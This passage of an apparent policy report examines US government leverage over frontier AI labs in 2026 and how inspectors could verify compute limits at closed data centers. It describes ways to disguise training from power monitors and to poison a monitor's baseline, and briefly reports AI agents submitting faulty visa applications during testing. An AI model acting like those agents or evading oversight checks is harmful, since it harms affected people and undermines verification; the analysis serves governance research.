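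Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said in June that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs, according to Lichtenberg. He said he had been warning other executives for six months. Karp blamed companies that attributed layoffs to AI, sometimes when the real cause was a competitor. Sam Altman of OpenAI has been more open to a limited public role. He first suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025, and in April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund to give citizens a share of AI's growth. He also met Senator Sanders in June. Altman's suggestions concern shares and income, so they don't show that he would accept a takeover.

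### Soft nationalization

In 2024 a group of AI governance researchers predicted that the government would gain control of the labs without buying them. They called the process soft nationalization and described 13 sets of levers that officials could use, each running from light regulation to near-complete control. The levers fall into four groups:

| Group | Levers |
|---|---|
| Management | Monitoring labs, helping to run them, joint projects |
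| Operations | Limits on development, customers, uses of models and computing |
| Security | Rules on staff, research secrecy, cybersecurity and containing models |
| Finance | Government shareholdings, special taxes or profit rules |

The researchers expected officials to use more of these measures as AI became more important to national security, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. They reasoned that the parent companies were worth over $1 trillion each, that their AI labs were closely integrated with the rest of their business, and that American policymakers generally preferred private competition. Critics replied that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would find a way around these obstacles. The researchers conceded that this was possible.

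By December 2026, the government had used levers from the first three groups. It tested models, ran joint projects with the labs through the Pentagon and the Genesis Mission, restricted one lab's foreign customers and asked another to limit a release. It had not capped the training of new models, put its own managers into a lab or, as far as is publicly known, bought shares in one. This fits the prediction that control would grow ahead of ownership.

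The growth has been less steady than "escalation" suggests. The June export order, the government's most forceful act on model releases, came ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any compulsory licensing. By September he was praising companies for policing themselves. The 2024 analysis also predicted that national security would drive events, but much of the 2026 debate over ownership has been about jobs and who gets the money.

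### Review before release

Government testing had begun before the June order. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements earlier.

The order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a more formal process. Officials design a classified benchmark of a model's ability to attack and defend computer networks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials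 to choose those partners.

A lab could ignore this process without breaking any law, because the order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that labs that take part may face probing questions about a model's design, training data and safety tests.

Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that officials finished the framework in early August but did not plan to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for the framework's release in September so that Congress could use it when writing its own rules.

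The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the process is voluntary in name only. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's newest models off the market. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that the President now decides in secret when companies may release their models.

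OpenAI probably felt pressure, given the timing, but one such case does not establish a licensing system. Formal licensing would be better for the companies in some ways, because a licensing law would normally give them published standards, a deadline and a decision they could appeal. The secrecy also affects foreign inspectors, since a lab could show them the model it had submitted but could not lawfully show them the classified benchmark or explain how the model had scored.

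### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company promised four things, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026):

- controls to monitor models during training and use, and to stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix any problems
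- an independent outside auditor to assess them
- an independent committee of the board to receive reports from the team and the auditor

The accord is voluntary and says only that turning the promises into law may make sense "over time". The auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four promises gives the government a right to see the results.

The promises may still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can influence what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign them. Someone harmed by a model might therefore cite a missing audit in a lawsuit. A company that falsely claimed in public to have an independent auditor could also face a case for deceiving its customers.

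### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its vice chairs include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force has 120 days to report, so its report would be due by 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement.

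At its first meeting in mid-October, the task force set out a way to ensure that companies carry out the accord, Clayton said in an interview quoted by RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). It also asked the President's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks and control of AI models.

The task force cannot compel labs to act, but it may recommend laws that would. It is considering mandatory reporting of incidents such as break-ins by AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Clayton gave an example of how the government already handles such incidents. After Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing, officials told the company to help those affected repair their systems. Two Democratic members of Congress doubted that a task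 force could replace enforceable rules.

If labs had to report incidents, a future inspectorate could use the reports as a list of what to ask about. If the reports went to an intelligence official, the government might classify its assessments of them, but a lab could normally still share its own account of an accident unless the reporting law prohibited it.

### What ownership would change for inspectors

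No court or treaty has settled how ownership would affect international inspections of AI labs. The conclusions here are inferences from American law on searches and secrecy.

Government ownership would remove one obstacle to international inspection. A private lab could refuse entry until officials obtained a warrant, as chemical plants can, but officials could agree to an inspection of a government lab themselves.

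Public ownership could also increase secrecy. If a lab became a federal agency, the government would own its existing model weights and its new research. Officials could then classify both if disclosure could damage national security, which would probably be easy to show for a frontier model. A public lab could instead publish its models, as Schneier and Sanders want, but that would depend on the administration in power.

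A large public shareholding, even half the stock, would probably not in itself let officials classify a lab's weights, because shareholders do not own the company's files. It would probably not make the company part of the government either. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that the passenger railroad Amtrak was part of the government for First Amendment purposes. Congress had created Amtrak by a special law to serve public goals, and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. Companies under the Sanders bill would not fit that description, so they would probably keep their own protection against searches.

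The Sanders commission might make inspections easier. A company can consent to an inspection, and the commission could use its votes to elect directors who would agree to one. Export law could still stop foreign inspectors from using the models after a company admitted them.

Which kind of lab would be easier to inspect therefore depends on the treaty:

| What the treaty allows | Private lab | Government lab | Probably easier to inspect |
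|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets covered during visits, but no refusal | Owner can insist on a warrant | Officials can consent at once | Government lab |
| The President may refuse a visit that may threaten security, as under the chemical weapons law | Warrant needed, and refusal possible | No warrant needed, but refusal more likely | Private lab, unless the President favors the visit |
| The state may leave out places associated with national security, as in the nuclear agreement | Exclusion hard to justify beyond the defense work | Exclusion could cover the whole site | Private lab |
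| Only civilian labs are covered | Covered, apart from military work | Outside the treaty if run as a defense program | Private lab |

In the earlier example of a data center with 100,000 chips, 5,000 served a secret Pentagon network. If a private company owned the site, the government's best claim to an exclusion would cover only those 5,000. If the government took over the lab and ran it as a defense program, it could claim an exclusion for all 100,000, which would hide 20 times as much computing from inspectors.

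A takeover meant to share profits would give officials less reason to make that claim than one meant to win a race with China. But a treaty cannot rely on the lab owner's motives, since a later President could turn a public research laboratory into a defense program. Negotiators could guard against this by applying the inspection rules to every large group of chips, regardless of its owner or purpose.

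## What inspectors could verify at closed sites

If the United States signed a treaty limiting training compute and then declared a frontier lab's main data center a national security site, foreign inspectors could not go in. They could still photograph the building from orbit, estimate its electricity use and ask chip makers what they sold and to whom. With some cooperation from the government, they could learn much more.

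Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four questions: whether the company used its chips as it declared, whether those uses followed the rules, whether the chips at known data centers did anything else, and whether there are undeclared data centers. Their RAND working paper proposes six largely separate ways to check: security features built into chips, devices that tap the network, sensors that measure power and other physical signals, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect cheaters could probably get around the first three until engineers have done much more work. The last three could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group.

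A data center that a government declares and then closes is not hidden, but the first three questions remain open. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described the difficulty when it introduced *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study of five families of AI agreements. Under an ideal scheme, each side could confirm that the other was following the rules while both kept their most important secrets. The Initiative wrote that this might be reasonable for road traffic data but impractical for state secrets.

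### What outsiders can see

Data centers are easiest to recognize by their cooling equipment. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a site with 10,000 H100s or equivalent chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look odd beside such a small building. At 1,000 chips the cooling looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The same work cites a program that searched satellite images and found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. This is a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

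Satellite images of a closed site would show the building's size and when it expanded, but not what the chips were doing. A government that wanted to hide a site could bury it or disguise it as a factory. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered the seabed and thought it less likely because repairs would be unmanageable there, even though power and cooling could be handled. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and staff often have to fix such faults by hand. Under a national security exclusion, a government would not need to hide the site, because it could build openly and refuse inspectors entry.

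A site's electricity use gives a rough ceiling on its number of chips. Inspectors could get the usage figures from the utility's records or from a meter on the supply line outside the fence, if the host government agreed. Neither would measure power from the site's own generators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that naval reactors produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough to run 100,000 H100s without the public grid.

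Sales records can show how many chips a government or lab has bought. They are useful because few companies can make the chips. TSMC of Taiwan dominates the advanced packaging, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organization Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the data centers it has located hold only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for even after more tracing. New chips would be fairly simple to track from the factory. Chips already sold are the larger problem, because owners can resell them or buy them through shell companies.

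Staff could also reveal what a site does. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named by OpenAI for GPT-4 and 1,254 named by Google for Gemini, and keeping that many people quiet is hard. But a secret program would employ fewer people, all with security clearances, and they could go to prison for talking to a foreign inspector. A treaty could protect them only if American law allowed them to report violations.

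### How small an exempt site would have to be

If inspectors know roughly how many chips a closed site holds, they can rearrange the earlier formula for training compute to find how long the site would need to break the limit:

time needed = C ÷ (N × p × u)

Here C is the limit in operations, N the number of chips, p the operations per second that each chip can perform, and u the share of that speed reached in practice. In this example, C is 10^26 operations and u is 40 percent. An older chip like the H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second and draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. For a newer chip, such as one from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, 2 × 10^15 operations per second and 2 kilowatts are reasonable round figures.

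| Chips at the site | Older chip: time and power | Blackwell chip: time and power |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days, 140 MW | 14 days, 200 MW |
| 10,000 | 290 days, 14 MW | 145 days, 20 MW |
| 5,000 | 580 days, 7 MW | 290 days, 10 MW |

The last row matches the earlier example of a data center in which 5,000 of 100,000 chips serve a classified Pentagon network. With the older chips, the excluded section would need more than a year and a half to reach the limit. If the Pentagon replaced them with the same number of Blackwells, the section could reach it in under ten months.

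The same formula shows how many chips could reach a given limit within a year. The strict limits in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare run from 10^24 to 10^27 operations:

| Limit (operations) | Older chips needed | Blackwell chips needed | Power with Blackwells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 80 | 40 | 0.08 MW |
| 10^25 | 800 | 400 | 0.8 MW |
| 10^26 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 8 MW |
| 10^27 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 80 MW |

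An exempt site therefore has to stay well below 4,000 Blackwell chips for a limit of 10^26 to have much effect. Even a 4,000-chip site uses only about 8 megawatts, less than the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably find data centers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets the lowest limit, 10^24. Under that limit, an exempt site could hold only a few dozen chips, so in practice the treaty could hardly allow exempt sites.

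These figures are for one site and one year. Several small exempt sites could share a training run, and a government could train for two years, so the treaty would have to cap each country's total exempt computing. It should set the cap in operations per second, because a cap on chips or megawatts would allow more computing with each new generation of hardware. For a training limit of 10^26 operations, the cap would have to be below about 8 × 10^18 operations per second, measured by the chips' rated speed. The cap would also have to fall as training methods became more efficient.

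### Counting chips inside

Enforcing such a cap requires counting the exempt chips. Under managed access, hosts would switch off screens and cover the racks, and inspectors would count chips and read serial numbers.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as feasible now, though it takes many people and does not provide continuous monitoring. Random sampling reduces the work. If the hosts had secretly moved 5 percent of the declared chips elsewhere, a check of 100 randomly chosen serial numbers would have a 99.4 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

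Sampling does not find extra chips in a room that inspectors never see. IAEA inspectors partly address a similar problem at nuclear plants by comparing the building with its plans, sometimes during construction. Sealed cameras could record any chips that arrive or leave between visits. A military site might refuse cameras inside but accept them at the loading dock.

Inspectors need to monitor what a site's chips do if the count shows that the site is above the cap, but they may not need to if it is below.

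### Power meters as monitors

Inspectors with a power meter outside the fence may be able to tell whether a data center is training a model. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second. The building's electricity use therefore rises and falls in a regular rhythm, which it doesn't do when the chips are answering customers' questions.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that tracks the rhythm of training in a datacentre's power use, even when that rhythm drifts. It needs only two readings a second. In simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs whose operators made no attempt to hide them, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Of the eight disguises they tried, only drastically varying the amount of work in each step was effective. This hid up to 73 percent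 of five-minute observations, but over a full day the program still detected at least 87 percent of the disguised runs.

In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result. If that held for large models, a hidden run of 10^26 operations would only match an undisguised run that used a quarter to a half as much computing. No one has tested the detection method at a real data center yet, and other machinery with a similar cycle can trigger false alarms. It is still one of the more promising options for a closed site because inspectors don't have to enter. The government might object that the readings would show when its military systems were busy.

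Measuring how much computing took place is harder than detecting training. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the voltage and even the data, all of which the operator controls. A second paper by the same researchers, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), measured Nvidia A100 chips and calculated how much undeclared work a power reading could miss. In the worst case, it was 116 percent of what the chips could do in their declared format. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster format. The paper also constructed a schedule that would hide at least 41 percent. The worst case fell to 5.9 percent under the tightest restrictions considered, which included letting the inspector re-run the declared work. That check would be impossible at a closed site that declared no work.

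Sensors on individual chips can do better. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson clamped a probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200. He recorded the current during permitted work and had a program flag anything different. With each of the five disguises he tried, the program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second intervals that contained forbidden training. When he hid training in short bursts among ordinary work, it caught all 188 bursts he scored, typically within three seconds.

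The monitor's weak point is the recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that someone who secretly ran training during part of the recording could keep the monitor from detecting hidden training. In one test, contaminating about 5 percent of the samples used to set the alarm threshold made one type of hidden training undetectable, and the monitor gave no sign of trouble. At a closed site, the government would probably insist on making this recording itself.

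### Watching the network

Another approach is to record what enters and leaves the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that sits on every outside cable and computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the original data. The inspectors keep the fingerprints and later pick some at random. The operator, who has kept the data, must then send the matching records to a secure facility, which checks that the declared work produced them. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have about a 96 percent chance of revealing it.

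The device exists only as a design, though its inventors think a small team could build a prototype in a few months. It would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out by cable, but it would not stop the training itself. Someone could still carry the weights out on a drive, or the military could use the model inside the building. The United States might also refuse to let classified traffic go to the secure facility, which the checks require.

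Taps between individual chips would reveal more about what the chips were computing. According to Baker and colleagues, the most complete taps would require manufacturers to redesign some of the equipment around the chips.

MIRI's draft treaty proposes a cruder method, restricting how fast chips can exchange data. Large-scale training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. An inspector could check the cables without reading any traffic, so this might suit a military site that runs models but does not train them. It would work less well if developers learned to train over slow connections, and they have been making progress on that.

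### Chips that report on themselves

A chip could also produce its own evidence. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software. That software could keep a record of each job and sign it with a secret key stored in the chip. The signed record might confirm that the chip had run a certain model on certain data without revealing either. In principle, a closed site could send out these records without letting anyone in.

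Using the chips' own security features would be the most precise method, but the chips are not yet trustworthy. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's features of this kind, according to Baker and colleagues. Engineers cannot repair most hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips in American data centers, so China would be relying on an American product to report American violations. The United States would have the same problem with Huawei's chips in China.

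### Re-running part of a training run

Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. A company regularly saves copies of the model during training. The inspectors choose two consecutive copies at random, load the earlier one onto computers they trust, and train it on the same data for the same number of steps. If the result closely matches the later copy, that part of the company's record is probably genuine.

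Both sides have to trust the facility where this happens. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side supply and operate the computers, while the inspected side guards the exits and controls everything that leaves. After the model was tested inside, little more than a pass or fail result would leave the facility. A neutral country could host it, but American officials would probably not send a military model abroad, since they do not allow even chemical samples from inspections to leave the United States.

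*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a more formal version of the method. The developer keeps a "tape" of the whole run, with a short mathematical summary of the model before and after each update. The inspector replays the recorded updates and checks that the summary after each one matches the summary before the next. The paper proves that a valid, honestly recorded run always passes, which would protect companies from false accusations. The check may miss dishonest runs, however, because small variations between computers can hide small changes, and a company might invent a plausible history for a model it had trained differently. Researchers are still developing tests for invented histories.

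Re-running training would suit a commercial model that the military later adapted, because the original training used no secret data. It would suit the adapted version much less, because the secret reports used to adapt it would also have to go into the facility. It also reveals nothing about an undeclared run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says all checks on chip use have this limitation, because they apply only to monitored chips and a violator would probably use a small, secret data center.

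### Inspectors at military bases

The United States has let foreign inspectors into places more secret than a data center. Under the New START treaty with Russia, in force from 2011 until February 2026, each country could inspect the other's missile, submarine and bomber bases up to 18 times a year. The inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts opened its front section to let them count the warheads, which had covers to hide their shape. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check with a radiation detector.

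The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers military sites. OPCW inspectors checked the chemical weapons stocks at US Army depots and monitored their destruction until the last were destroyed in Kentucky in July 2023. Inspectors under these treaties came specifically to see military sites, so the government could hardly argue that a site was off limits because it was military.

Supporters of AI inspections can argue that inspectors could count chips the way they counted warheads, with the government covering the server racks as it covered the warheads. The military may have good reasons to hide what a model does, but those reasons seldom apply to the number of chips it runs on.

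The comparison with warheads is weaker for everything beyond counting chips. A warhead is a weapon whatever its owner plans to do with it, so a treaty that limits warheads need only count them. A chip looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or sorting supply orders. An inspector with access to model weights could also copy them unnoticed, whereas one who sees a covered warhead cannot copy its design. If a treaty required the host to destroy a dangerous model, the host could delete one copy in front of the inspectors and keep another.

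Nuclear experts faced a similar problem when they wanted to confirm that a container held plutonium from a warhead without learning its exact composition. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on detectors with an "information barrier", which would take the secret measurement and show inspectors only whether the material met agreed criteria. They built prototypes, but neither country put them into use. A jointly guarded facility for re-running AI training would be a far more complicated information barrier, because it would have to run large programs written by the side under suspicion, while the plutonium detector only had to check a few fixed properties of a piece of metal.

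Military status is therefore a poor reason to refuse a chip count, though a better one to refuse access to weights and data. The United States may also have less reason to accept inspectors under an AI treaty than it had under the old treaties. It accepted Russian inspectors because it badly wanted to send its own to Russia, and it had already decided to give up the chemical weapons that the OPCW inspected.

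### What China could claim in return

Any exclusion the United States wrote into a treaty would also be available to China. If American officials could exclude whatever they considered "associated with" national security, as they can under the nuclear agreement, Chinese officials could do the same in China.

They could easily find such associations. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes how the Chinese government steers private AI companies through party channels, data rules, purchasing and control over computing power. Chinese policy officially treats development and security as inseparable, so China could cite it for almost any leading lab without taking the lab over or giving it a defense contract.

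Excluding even a small share of chips from inspection could let a country hide a large training run. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million frontier AI chips to China. If China excluded 5 percent of them, and each performed like an H100, the 56,000 excluded chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 52 days. The United States has more chips, so the same percentage would let it hide more computing. But with these exclusions, it could not confirm that China was keeping to the limit, which was its reason to sign.

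The Cairo Review expects suspicion to grow in any case. As Washington stresses AI's military importance and denies China the technology, Beijing has more reason to see American labs as part of a national security project. Each side could then use the other's secrecy to justify its own.

Fear of such imitation has influenced governments before, though it did not always make them more open. In 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a draft chemical weapons treaty that would have let inspectors into government sites at short notice with no right of refusal. The Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987. The prospect of Soviet inspectors at secret American sites then led the United States to propose weaker rules by 1991. The managed access in the final Convention reflects that retreat.

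When relations are bad, the threat of retaliation may not restrain anyone. In 2014 Russia limited observation flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic, under the Open Skies Treaty. The United States responded in 2017 by limiting Russian flights over Hawaii. It left the treaty in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021. Inspections under the New START treaty stopped during the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia declared its bases temporarily exempt, complaining that sanctions and visa rules kept its inspectors from traveling. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the United States responded by revoking Russian inspectors' visas. In both cases Russia acted knowing that it would probably lose access to American sites or airspace.

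Retaliation deters a government only if it values what its own inspectors learn abroad more than what it can hide at home. The United States might well value inspections in China that highly, because it knows less about where China's chips are than China can learn about American chips from company announcements and building permits. China's interest is harder to judge. China might gain most from seeing how American labs work, but Washington would be least willing to allow that.

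An equal cap on exempt computing would make the exchange more predictable than mutual promises to be reasonable would. Each country could keep a small amount of computing secret for its military, and each would know the most the other could do with it. China would probably object that equal caps still left the United States with far more computing outside the exempt sites. American officials would object that the cap forced them to reveal how much computing their most secret programs used. The United States and the Soviet Union overcame a similar objection when they told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.
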